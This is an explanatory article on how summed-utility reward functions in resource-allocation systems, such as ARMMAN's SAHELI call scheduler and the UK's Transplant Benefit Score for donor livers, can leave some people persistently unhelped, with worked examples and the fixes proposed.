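# Summed-utility objectives and individual protections in AI reward design

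## Reward functions, individual outcomes and the sum

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns to act in ways that make a number as large as possible over time. Health programmes and other services that cannot reach everyone have begun to use it to decide who gets help. Designers usually calculate the number by scoring how each person fares and adding the scores. The total can be high even when some people receive nothing. Whether that is acceptable, and what designers can do about it, depends partly on ethics and partly on how the total works.

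### Reward, policy and return

A reward function is a rule that gives the system a number for each situation or action. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. It may specify one action for each situation, or assign probabilities to several actions, and the system then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The return is the reward added up over time.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, places these parts inside the field's standard model, the Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another after each action, the rewards, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full today, as 0.9 next week and as 0.729 in three weeks. The return is then

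G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Since chance affects what happens, the system aims for the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the ways events could run.

In India, the nonprofit ARMMAN sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, and roughly 22% of them drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that the programme has 200,000 mothers at any one time and staff for only 1,000 live calls a week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system used to allocate these calls, which went into use in April 2022 and reached more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI's policy chooses which mothers to call each week, and its reward function gives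 1 for each mother who listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week and 0 for each mother who did not.

The designers chose listening as a stand-in for health in that reward because the phone system records it. Verma and colleagues later checked the stand-in by interviewing mothers after delivery, including some who had received calls and some whom the system would have picked but nobody called. The mothers who had received calls scored higher on whether they were still taking calcium pills (0.306 against 0.244), so in this case listening seems to have tracked something relevant to health.

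### One return for each person

SAHELI's total combines the returns for thousands of mothers, so it doesn't show how any one of them fared. Seeing that requires keeping the returns separate. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) give each of N stakeholders a separate reward function. A stakeholder may be a person or a group, such as an age bracket. Running a policy then produces one return for each stakeholder, listed as G₁, G₂, …, G_N.

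Comparing two policies' lists of individual returns is easy when one list is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. Usually, though, each policy is better for different people. One might do more for older mothers, for example, and another for poorer ones. Choosing between them requires a welfare function, a rule that turns each list into one number. Many such functions exist, and Kim and colleagues found that even a small change in the function can lead to a dramatically different policy.

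The sum is the plainest welfare function. A system with a summed objective looks for the policy π that makes

J(π) = E[G₁] + E[G₂] + … + E[G_N]

as large as possible, where E[G₁] is the expected return of person 1 under that policy. Everyone's return has the same weight, and nothing about the list matters except its total. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the bluntest illustration: a policy that yields 10 to one user and 0 to another beats a policy that yields 4 to each, because 10 is more than 8.

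Some engineers use the average instead of the sum. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, requires a welfare function to equal c whenever every person's return is c, a condition that the average meets and the sum does not. For a fixed set of people, the average is just the sum divided by a constant, so both rank all policies in the same order.

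Economists and philosophers call a summed-utility objective utilitarian. According to Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, designers generally adopt it when an AI system affects many users, even though maximizing the total may mean sacrificing some of them. Whether it is right to add up benefits across people is a moral question, but the practice arose in AI mostly for technical reasons.

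### Why engineers default to the sum

Simplicity is part of it. A designer who adds returns with equal weight does not have to say how much worse off one person must be before a gain to that person counts for more. The larger part is that sums can be taken in any order. Writing rᵢ,ₜ for the reward of person i at time t,

Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ rᵢ,ₜ

Totalling each person's rewards over time and then adding across people gives the same result as adding everyone's rewards at each moment and then totalling over time. An engineer can therefore add up the whole population's reward at each step and give the system that single number, without tracking each person's rewards separately. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) derives this for any sum with fixed weights and notes that standard methods can solve the resulting single-reward problem.

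Those methods split a long problem into short ones. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. The reward already collected is a constant, so the system may ignore it.

Most other welfare functions do not allow this. Suppose two people receive rewards of 0 and 3 in one week, and 3 and 0 in the next, with no discounting (the *Survey* uses the same figures for a more complicated function). Each ends with a return of 3. Let the welfare function be the smaller of the two returns. It gives 3 when applied to the final returns, but 0 when applied to each week's rewards and then added up, because one person receives nothing each week. The sum gives 6 either way. A system designed to raise the smaller return must therefore keep track of who has received what. Fan and colleagues compare it to an assistant that buys dessert for a household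 with clashing tastes and has to keep track of whose favourite it bought last week.

Some alternatives to the sum are much harder to optimize. Fan and colleagues studied a well-known one that multiplies people's returns instead of adding them. They proved that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee getting arbitrarily close to the best policy. Their proof applies when one calculates welfare for each possible run of events and then averages the results. Efficient methods exist if one averages each person's return first and then applies the function.

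With a sum, the designer does not have to make that choice of order. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish between applying a function to many rewards at every time step, to their totals over a single run, and to their averages over many runs. The same policy is best in all three cases if the function is a fixed weighted sum. Otherwise the best policies may differ, and the designer has to decide which one serves people's interests. However, *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a policy optimal for the step-by-step sum will generally fail to maximise a welfare function that favours the worse off, so a designer cannot count on training with the sum to produce a fair result.

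Summed objectives have also worked in practice. In a seven-week pilot with 23,003 mothers, Verma and colleagues compared calls scheduled by their method with calls made in a simple rotation and with no calls. Their method cut the fall in listening by 32% compared with no calls, while the rotation cut it by 5.2%, too little to distinguish from chance. The evidence that the method beat the rotation directly was weaker (p = 0.098), but a programme short of staff has reason to prefer it because it directed health workers' time to mothers for whom the system predicted a call would make a difference.

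### Predicted level and predicted benefit

A person's predicted level (how well they are expected to fare) is easy to confuse with their predicted benefit (how much better they are expected to fare with help than without it). A patient who will almost certainly recover without treatment has a high level and a low benefit. A patient whom no available treatment can help also has a low benefit, but may have a low level.

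Only the benefit affects a summed objective's choice of whom to help. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, write a household's outcome as Y⁰ + T·Δ, where Y⁰ is the outcome without help, Δ is the benefit, and T is 1 if the household gets help and 0 if it does not. Adding this up over all households gives

ΣY⁰ + ΣT·Δ

The first part is the same whoever gets help, so a planner who maximises the sum can ignore it. A planner who can help a hundred households at the same cost each will choose the hundred with the largest Δ, the benefit from help. How poor or well off a household is matters only if it helps to predict Δ. Someone with "low predicted value" in such a system is someone predicted to benefit little, and may be rich or poor.

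The distinction matters in practice because the worst off do not always gain the most from help, though many agencies act as though they do. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, note that it is common to offer help to those with the worst predicted outcomes, partly because old records are enough to predict a person's outcome. Predicting how much someone would benefit from help is harder, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. A reliable estimate therefore normally requires a randomised trial.

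Sharma and Wilder tested the assumption on five such trials: grants to very poor families in India, a job training programme, a licorice solution against sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at greater risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average. In the job training trial, the average benefit was about the same at every level of risk. In all five, the estimates were very uncertain, and benefits differed widely between people at the same level of risk.

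In other cases, forecasts of need and forecasts of benefit pick out different people. Haushofer and colleagues studied cash transfers to 4,749 eligible households in rural Kenya and compared the half they predicted to be most deprived with the half they predicted to gain most. Without the transfer, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per head than the other group, but the transfer's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half predicted to gain most. Household size explained much of the difference between the groups, because larger households both gained more from the transfer and fared better without it. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a similar pattern among more than 53,000 college students who received reminders to renew their financial aid. Targeting the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and targeting those in the middle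 worked best. For unemployment services, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that how long a person was predicted to stay unemployed was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

So a low level is a poor guide to benefit, and the relation between the two varies by programme. Estimates of benefit can also be unreliable. When Sharma and Wilder used only the information a real agency would have, choosing by estimated benefit clearly beat choosing by risk in just one of the five trials, the one on class sizes. A system that maximises a sum relies on these estimates, so a person may miss out because an estimate is wrong.

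### The clinic example

In an invented example, a health worker can visit two of four patients each week. The reward is 1 for each patient who takes the medicine that week and 0 for each who does not, so a patient's expected reward equals their chance of taking it.

| Patient | Chance without a visit | Chance with a visit | Predicted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
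| C | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With no visits, the expected number of patients taking the medicine is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.7. Visiting A and B adds 0.4 and 0.3, which raises the total to 2.4. The other five pairs give lower totals: 2.25 for A and C, 2.2 for A and D, 2.15 for B and C, 2.1 for B and D, and 1.95 for C and D. A system that maximises the sum therefore visits A and B.

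C and D both go without a visit because their numbers in the last column are small, but their situations are very different. C will probably take the medicine anyway, with a chance of 0.7, which is not far below the chances A and B have after their visits. D's chance is only 0.1. D gets no visit because one would raise that chance only slightly, not because the chance is low to begin with. A has the second-lowest chance of the four and is still first in line for a visit.

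In the example, a visit affects only the week in which it takes place and the chances never change, so the clinic can decide each week separately. Real patients improve and relapse, and a call today may alter next month. SAHELI allows for this with a restless bandit, a model in which a planner with a fixed budget chooses whom to help each period while everyone's condition keeps changing. The system gives each mother a priority score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest bonus for *not* calling her that would leave the planner indifferent between calling and not calling. In the clinic, that bonus equals the predicted benefit, 0.4 for A and 0.1 for D. Both the clinic and SAHELI help those with the highest scores until the budget runs out.

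Designers can protect a patient like D from that ranking in three ways. Fairness weights make a gain count for more when it goes to someone worse off. Floors guarantee each person or group a minimum outcome or a minimum chance of being helped. Limits on treatment forbid certain ways of treating a person, however much they would add to the total.

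## How maximising a sum leaves some people with nothing

In the clinic example, the health worker who maximises the sum visits A and B every week. After a year A and B have had 52 visits each, and C and D have had none.

### Ranking by benefit

The clinic's ranking by predicted benefit gives the highest total because a planner can improve any other plan by swapping two people. If a plan includes someone who would gain 0.15 and leaves out someone who would gain 0.30 at the same cost, swapping them raises the total by 0.15. When no such swap remains, everyone who gets help has a predicted benefit at least as large as that of anyone who does not.

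When people need different amounts of a resource, the planner ranks them by benefit per unit of it. Suppose a six-minute phone call did as much for D as an hour-long visit. D's benefit of 0.10 would then be 1.0 per hour of the health worker's time, compared with 0.40 for A, and D would move from the bottom of the list to the top. This ranking can leave a little of the resource unused when the next person on the list needs more than remains, which might matter in a clinic with four patients but hardly does in a programme with thousands.

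The list turns small differences in predicted benefit into large differences in treatment. If C's predicted benefit were 0.29 instead of 0.15, C would still rank below B, at 0.30, and would get no visits all year. Giving C one of B's visits would lower the total by only 0.01, but that is enough to rule it out. At 0.31, C would get all 52 of B's visits. Few programmes can estimate benefits that finely, and the estimates in the five trials that Sharma and Wilder examined were much too uncertain to distinguish 0.29 from 0.31.

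### The Whittle index

The restless bandit, the model behind SAHELI, also accounts for how a call today affects later weeks. Verma and colleagues place each mother in one of two states, listening or not listening. For each state, the model includes her probability of listening next week with a call and without one, four probabilities in all.

With N mothers there are 2^N combinations of states, and computer scientists know no efficient general method for finding the exact best policy. The Whittle index, which Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, is a shortcut that treats each mother separately. It is the weekly bonus for not calling her at which calling and not calling are equally good. Setting those two values equal and rearranging gives

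W = γ × (p₁ − p₀) × (V₁ − V₀)

Here p₁ is her chance of listening next week after a call, and p₀ is her chance without one. V₁ and V₀ are the expected future rewards, bonuses included, if she starts next week listening or not listening, respectively. The discount factor γ appears because the call takes effect a week later. V₁ and V₀ depend on the bonus, so a computer finds W by trying different values and narrowing the range.

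The index therefore multiplies the immediate effect of a call by the value of what follows. Suppose two mothers are not listening this week. A call would raise each one's chance of listening next week from 0.2 to 0.5, but would not change the chance for a mother who is already listening. Once listening, the first mother has a 0.9 chance of listening again the following week, and the second has a 0.3 chance. With γ = 0.9, the first mother's index is about 0.73 and the second's is about 0.30. A call has the same immediate effect on both, but the first mother ranks well ahead because the effect on her lasts longer.

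Each index depends only on one mother's probabilities and current state, so a computer can calculate thousands of them separately. The shortcut works if the problem is "indexable", meaning that if the planner should leave a mother alone at one bonus, the planner should also leave her alone at any higher bonus. Under further conditions, the total comes close to the best possible when the population is large.

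### People whom the ranking never reaches

The method sets no minimum on how often anyone gets help. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues point out in *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021) that existing theory doesn't guarantee how a Whittle policy will distribute help, or any one person's chance of getting it. In their model, help always improves a person's prospects, so a planner responsible for only one person would help them every time. With many people and a small budget, someone can have a positive index at every step and still never rank high enough to get help.

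It might seem that a person who has gone without help for long enough must eventually rise to the top. In many of these models, however, the planner observes someone's condition only when helping them. In between, the planner relies on a probability that the person is doing well, and this probability drifts towards a fixed value. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, give that value as

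p₀₁ / (1 + p₀₁ − p₁₁)

where p₀₁ is the chance of recovering without help and p₁₁ the chance of staying well without it. With chances of 0.2 and 0.9, the probability settles at about 0.67. The index settles with it. If it settles below the level needed for help, more waiting changes nothing.

Herlihy and colleagues measured how often this happens in the smallest possible case. They simulated 1,000 pairs of people and used a Whittle policy to choose which member of each pair to help at each of 365 steps. In 515 pairs, the two people's indices never overlapped, whatever happened to either of them, so one person got help every time and the other never did. In most of the remaining pairs, the two received help about equally often, and few pairs fell in between.

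Larger simulations show the same split. Li and Varakantham simulated 100 people who moved between a good and a bad state, each with different chances of doing so. The planner could help 10 of them at each of 1,000 steps, and the reward was the number of people in the good state. A rotation would have helped each person 100 times. Under the Whittle policy, almost half never received help, while about 30% received it more than 50 times. In *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Varakantham (2022) ran a similar simulation for only 100 steps and again found that almost half the people received no help. The longer run is stronger evidence because its length rules out a lack of time as the explanation.

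Prins (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Resource Allocation in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 500 people, of whom 25 received help at each step. Herlihy and colleagues, who include Prins, later summarised this work as showing that Whittle policies tend to give all the help to a few people and neglect most of the population. Li and Varakantham, like Prins, responded by guaranteeing a minimum amount of help.

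All these people are simulated, and the researchers chose the probabilities that describe them. The "almost half" figure applies to those simulated populations, and a different mix of people or a different budget would give a different share.

### Live calls at ARMMAN

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) ran the seven-week ARMMAN pilot that compared the index policy with a rotation, described in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. They had too little data on any one mother to estimate her four probabilities, so they sorted mothers into 40 clusters and gave everyone in a cluster the same estimates. This left 80 possible index values, two for each cluster, so whole groups of mothers rose or fell in the ranking together.

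The index policy drew its calls from four clusters in the first week and seven in the second, while the rotation drew from 20. Every first-week call under the index policy went to a mother who was not listening, compared with 64% of calls under the rotation. By the seventh week, 31.2% of those non-listening mothers had started listening again, against 13.7% of those called in the rotation. Concentrating the calls therefore did better as measured by the reward. Over the whole pilot, about 20% of the mothers in each group received a call.

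In the deployed system, unlike in the simulations, the same few women cannot receive every call. ARMMAN discourages repeated calls to a woman whose listening has not changed, and *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system may select each woman only once. Even so, the plan in that paper's trial was to call about 35% of the women in the treatment group, which left most of them without a call.

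Staff at ARMMAN had doubts about which mothers the system ranked near the top. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) interviewed them for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* and learned that the system was giving similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for little education, low income and not owning a phone. Many calls were going to women who scored 0 or 1. Staff thought these women had other sources of support and gained little from a call.

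Changing the reward so that only high-risk mothers count can still leave most of them with no chance of a call. Jain and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on 2,127 mothers in Mumbai, with 71 calls a week. They fixed the reward for each low-risk mother at 0.3 whether she listened or not, so that calling her could never raise the total. For high-risk mothers they kept the usual reward of 1 for listening and 0 for not listening. Of the 597 high-risk mothers, 388 then had no chance of a call. The new reward shifted calls to the high-risk group, but the system was still maximising a sum within that group, so it concentrated the calls on the mothers whose listening would rise most.

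Jain and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would produce a given set of good decisions. They made these examples by taking past call schedules and randomly moving calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers. The resulting rewards differed from mother to mother, and only 7 high-risk mothers had no chance of a call. This too was a simulation, and the researchers said the method needed more work before it could be deployed.

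*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) stresses that ARMMAN participants who are not selected for a live call still get the same automated messages as everyone else, and can request a live call free of charge by ringing and hanging up. Few seem to do so, since requests in the pilot came to less than a tenth of the number of calls ARMMAN initiated. ARMMAN staff who examined the selected mothers found no specific bias, and 94% of those mothers were below the poverty line, which is some reassurance that the system was not favouring the better off. But Verma and colleagues put the share of all participants below the World Bank's poverty line at about 90%, so the 94% figure is little evidence that calls went to the poorest.

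The way designers train the prediction also affects who gets a call, so a mother's place on the list can depend on a technical choice that has nothing to do with her. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* compares two methods with the same goal. The first trains a model to predict listening as accurately as possible and then ranks the mothers. The second trains the model directly on how well the resulting ranking performs. Of the mothers selected by the first method, 13% had already given birth, compared with 2.8% for the second. In a later trial with 9,000 mothers, Verma and colleagues found that the second method cut the fall in listening by 31% compared with no calls, while the first cut it by 10%, with 300 calls a week under each method.

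### How neglect compounds

The clinic example leaves out what happens to C and D over a year without visits. If C slowly declines until C's numbers match D's, C's chance of taking the medicine without a visit drops from 0.7 to 0.1, and the benefit of a visit drops from 0.15 to 0.10. C then needs help more than before but ranks lower for a visit. Li and Varakantham describe this cycle in public health programmes, where people who never talk to a health worker move into bad states in which help achieves little, so the system continues to pass them over.

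A restless bandit guards against some of this, because the gap between V₁ and V₀ includes the loss from future decline. Mate and colleagues simulated a mix of mothers who drift back to listening on their own and mothers who may never return once they stop. A planner that looked only one week ahead could do worse than one that chose at random, while the Whittle policy did well throughout. The distinction mattered for the real cohort, since 48% of the mothers had less than a 0.2 chance of returning to listening in a given week without a call. People whose decline would take many calls to prevent remain exposed, because the index takes their decline into account but still ranks them below others whom a call would help more.

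The ranking also makes overestimates more likely to be corrected than underestimates. Suppose a visit to A adds only 0.05, not the estimated 0.40. The health worker visits A every week, so the mistake soon shows up in the records. Now suppose a visit to D would add 0.35, not the estimated 0.10. Nobody visits D, so there is no record of what a visit does for D, and the estimate stays at 0.10.

Mate and colleagues faced this shortage of evidence. ARMMAN had plenty of data on how mothers behaved without calls, but little on how they behaved after one. For a few clusters it had none, so the team filled the gaps with a rule of thumb. A system that then calls women from only four clusters in a week adds evidence about only those four. The rotation in the same pilot was less effective at keeping mothers listening, but it called women from 20 clusters and so produced evidence about many whom the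 index policy had skipped. Even choosing the right outcome to predict would not solve this problem.

People who get poor service may also leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models this for systems such as speech recognisers, which designers commonly train to make the average error across all users, and so the total, as small as possible. In the model, the more errors a group of users experiences, the fewer of them return. The size of each group changes according to

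users next round = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

In an invented example, a service has 110 users in one group and 90 in another, and must choose between two settings. The first setting makes an error for 10% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one, and the second does the reverse. Every user who encounters an error leaves, and 10 new people join each group every round. The first setting produces 47 errors and the second 53, so a designer who minimises total errors picks the first. After one round, the groups number 109 and 64. The first setting would now produce 36.5 expected errors and the second 50, a wider gap than before because the smaller group has shrunk. Under the first setting, the groups eventually settle at 100 and 25 users.

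Over the same period the average error falls from 23.5% to 16%, but only because many of the people with bad service have left. Nobody is getting better service, yet a designer who watched only the average would conclude that the system was improving. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* adds that a system can begin with little difference between groups and still become unfair in this way. It proposes minimising the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error.

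*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the model to other services and examines how group sizes change when designers impose various fairness rules. People stay for different reasons depending on the service, such as a correct medical diagnosis or an approved loan. Both papers assume that how people are treated affects whether they leave, and the strength of this effect will vary in practice.

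There is some direct evidence of the link at ARMMAN. Dasgupta and colleagues found that listening fell by 8.5% among women whom the system would have selected but nobody called, and rose by 3.6% among women who did receive calls. A woman who stops answering altogether also loses her chance of a call, because the system considers only women who have answered at least one automated message in the previous four weeks. This rule is meant to avoid wasting calls on dead numbers. In the trial, removing inactive women reduced the 34,453 registered to 19,970. Some of those removed had presumably changed their numbers, but any who had lost interest were also excluded, even though the service is intended to win such women back.

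### When a sum spreads help

With a large enough budget, maximising the sum means helping everyone who would benefit at all. The clinic would need four visits a week to do this. With three, it would add C but still leave out D.

Help also spreads if each further round of it does less for the same person. Suppose the health worker can make one visit a week for four weeks and may see the same patient repeatedly. If every visit to A adds 0.40, A gets all four. If each repeat visit adds 60% as much as the one before, A's second visit is worth 0.24 and B's second 0.18, both more than C's first at 0.15, so A and B get two visits each. All four patients get a visit only if the benefit falls fast enough that a second visit to A is worth less than a first visit to D. This happens if each repeat visit adds a fifth as much as the one before, since A's second visit is then worth 0.08 and D's first is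 worth 0.10.

ARMMAN's programme shows signs of such shrinking. Dasgupta and colleagues found that calls made no detectable difference to later survey answers about health among women who enrolled in the last of the three months studied. The researchers attribute this to the women already listening more than the earlier groups. Because the messages repeat the important information, listening a little more taught them little new.

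In other cases benefits grow with repetition, and then a sum can neglect someone even when there is no difference between people at all. Herlihy and colleagues consider a planner who gives each person a fixed chance of help at every step. In the long run a person spends this share of the time in the good state:

f = r / (1 − q + r)

where r is the chance of recovering from the bad state, q is the chance of staying in the good one, and both rise with the chance of help. Imagine two identical people and enough budget to help one of them at a time. If help raises r from 0.1 to 0.4 and leaves q at 0.8, sharing it equally gives a total of 1.11, while giving it all to one person gives 1.00. The sum is higher when they share. But if help raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves r at 0.2, sharing gives 0.80 and giving everything to one person gives 0.95. Uninterrupted help keeps that person well for long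 stretches, and occasional help does much less.

Herlihy and colleagues prove that everyone in their model belongs to one of the two types. The best plan gives all but at most one person of the second type either the highest or the lowest chance of help that the rules allow. The lowest chance is zero unless someone has set a minimum.

If people are identical, a planner can avoid singling out particular people to go without. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* proves that in this case the policy with the highest sum, among those that ignore who is who, is also the best policy under a broad class of fairness measures. Those measures are based on each person's expected return. If a planner tossed a coin once to decide which of the two people to help, both would have the same expected return, but one would still get no help.

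## Wrong prediction or wrong objective: donor livers in the United Kingdom

If such a system passes someone over, they might object that it underestimated how much help would benefit them. Or they might accept the estimate and object to the rule that help goes wherever it adds most to the total. Better data can resolve the first objection but not the second, because some people really would gain less than others.

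People in the United Kingdom have objected to both the predictions and the objective used to allocate donor livers. A statistical score ranks patients using regression models that estimate survival from past patients' records. Its objective is a sum of predicted days of life, although the score is not a learning agent. It does not try out actions, and its estimates change only when statisticians update them.

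### The Transplant Benefit Score

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, introduced the present scheme in March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and that each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. The scheme replaced this with a national list and a formula. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's two aims as gaining more years of life from the livers transplanted and reducing deaths among people waiting.

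The formula is the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines it as a patient's expected survival with the liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, diagnosis and blood results, and 6 about the donor, so a patient's score can differ from one liver to the next. It counts survival over five years only. If S₁(t) is the patient's chance of being alive t days from now with the transplant, and S₀(t) is the chance without it, then

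score = [S₁(1) − S₀(1)] + [S₁(2) − S₀(2)] + … + [S₁(1,826) − S₀(1,826)]

Adding up the daily chances of being alive gives the expected number of days lived. The score is therefore the expected number of days a transplant would add within five years (1,826 days).

When a liver becomes available, the system scores the eligible patients whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if the transplant centre declines it, the offer goes to the patient with the next highest score. This is the clinic's rule applied to a single visit, and it can leave the same people at the bottom of the list for the same reason. Unlike a restless bandit, the system scores patients only for the liver on offer, without accounting for later ones.

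Some livers go to patients by other routes. Patients in immediate danger come first, and livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped go to regional centres, which choose the recipient. Each liver that reaches the main list has a 10% chance of going instead to patients with "variant syndromes", whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. One woman on that list had itching so severe that she could barely sleep. Allen and colleagues report that, in the first two years, the score governed the offer of 68% of livers donated after brain-stem death.

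### Why older patients score higher

In 2024 a group of researchers calculated scores for patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, filling in some details with synthetic data. They had usable records for 1,808 people, and compared those aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49. The two groups were equally ill by the usual measure, the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which comes from blood tests. Each had a median of 56. Their predicted survival was very different:

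| Age group | Median days with a transplant | Median days without | Difference | Median benefit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over | 1,599 | 263 | 1,336 | 1,317 |
| 25 to 49 | 1,573 | 861 | 712 | 706 |

The last two columns differ slightly because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. In both columns, the older group's predicted benefit is almost twice the younger group's.

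Nearly all of that gap comes from survival without a transplant, where the groups are 598 days apart, compared with 26 days with a transplant. The five-year limit largely explains why the difference after a transplant is so small. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of recipients live at least five years, so most groups of patients have an expected survival of around 4.5 years out of a possible 5. The score can therefore barely distinguish between patients by how well they would do after the operation.

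If help brings everyone to about the same point, whoever starts lowest gains the most. In the clinic example, if a visit raised every patient's chance of taking the medicine to 0.80, D would gain 0.70 and move from last place to first. The liver score works in much the same way. It is designed to measure benefit, but in practice it ranks patients mostly by how soon they would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because survival after transplant was supposed to be the new scheme's main advantage.

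The limit also leaves out any years a patient gains after the fifth. In an invented example, an older patient would live 263 days without a transplant and 12 years with one, and a younger patient would live 861 days without and 30 years with. Over their whole lives, the transplant adds about 11.3 years for the older patient and 27.6 for the younger. Over five years, it adds 4.3 for the older patient and 2.6 for the younger, so the older patient gets the liver.

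The real medians are 611 days apart. A typical younger patient would therefore match a typical older patient if a transplant gave the younger one about 20 months more additional life after year five. Narayanan and colleagues think younger patients probably would gain more over a lifetime. Lifting the five-year limit would not help every young patient, though, because some would survive longer than that without a transplant, and those years would count too.

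The scheme's developers chose a five-year limit because they had no data beyond that. A patient group had objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would understate what younger patients stood to gain. NHS Blood and Transplant kept the limit when it revised the score in 2022.

Critics have sometimes overstated the effect. In November 2023 the *Financial Times* quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score over three financial years, and that another 285 in that age group had received one by other routes. Younger patients can therefore get priority through the score, but most of those who received a liver got it another way. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak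 NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

The estimates may also be wrong. The Edinburgh figures imply that a 65-year-old will die much sooner than a 35-year-old whose liver disease is equally severe. That could be true, but waiting-list records are poor evidence either way. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper for the committee that oversees the scheme, acknowledges that the records contain few deaths more than two years after listing, because by then most patients have had a transplant, died or left the list. The younger group's median of 861 days without a transplant falls in that later period.

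### Deaths on the waiting list

The scheme at first performed well against its own aims. Allen and colleagues, who include its developers, compared outcomes before and after its introduction. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly (p < 0.0001), patients lived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not worsen.

Later results are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, gives the share of patients who died, or became too ill to stay on the list, within a year of joining it. This share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, depending on the year. Some of the later years include the pandemic, when several centres closed temporarily and NHS Blood and Transplant suspended the score for over three months.

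It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the score. The scheme replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time, which by itself would let a liver go to a sicker patient in another region. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change and a better estimate of who was likely to die soon produced most of the improvement. If so, the drop in deaths is good evidence for sending livers to the patients in most danger, but weaker evidence for ranking patients by benefit.

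### The correction for cancer patients

Patients with liver cancer faced a different problem, which Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) highlighted in *The Lancet* in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The score used one set of models for patients with cancer and another for everyone else. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, the models therefore predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. This lowered the predicted benefit for cancer patients, so they rarely received a liver through the score in its first three years.

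This was a wrong prediction, and statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant tried to correct it. Their 2021 paper covers 1,194 patient registrations from the scheme's first full year. People with hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver, made up 21% of the patients but received 12% of the transplants. The team ran 14 simulations of who would have received each liver under different versions of the score. In some versions, they replaced the waiting-list records with published survival figures. The figures for cancer came from patients who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never received one.

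Small changes to the models had large effects. Depending on the version, cancer patients came first for anywhere from 2% to 24% of the livers. The versions compare as follows, with years of life estimated by the same survival model throughout:

| Version of the score | Livers for which a cancer patient came first | Deaths and removals from the list | Estimated years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use at the time | 5% | 49 | 4,086 |
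| Highest estimated total | 3% | 51 | 4,131 |
| Most livers for cancer patients | 24% | 52 | 3,659 |
| Recommended | 15% | 48 | 3,886 |

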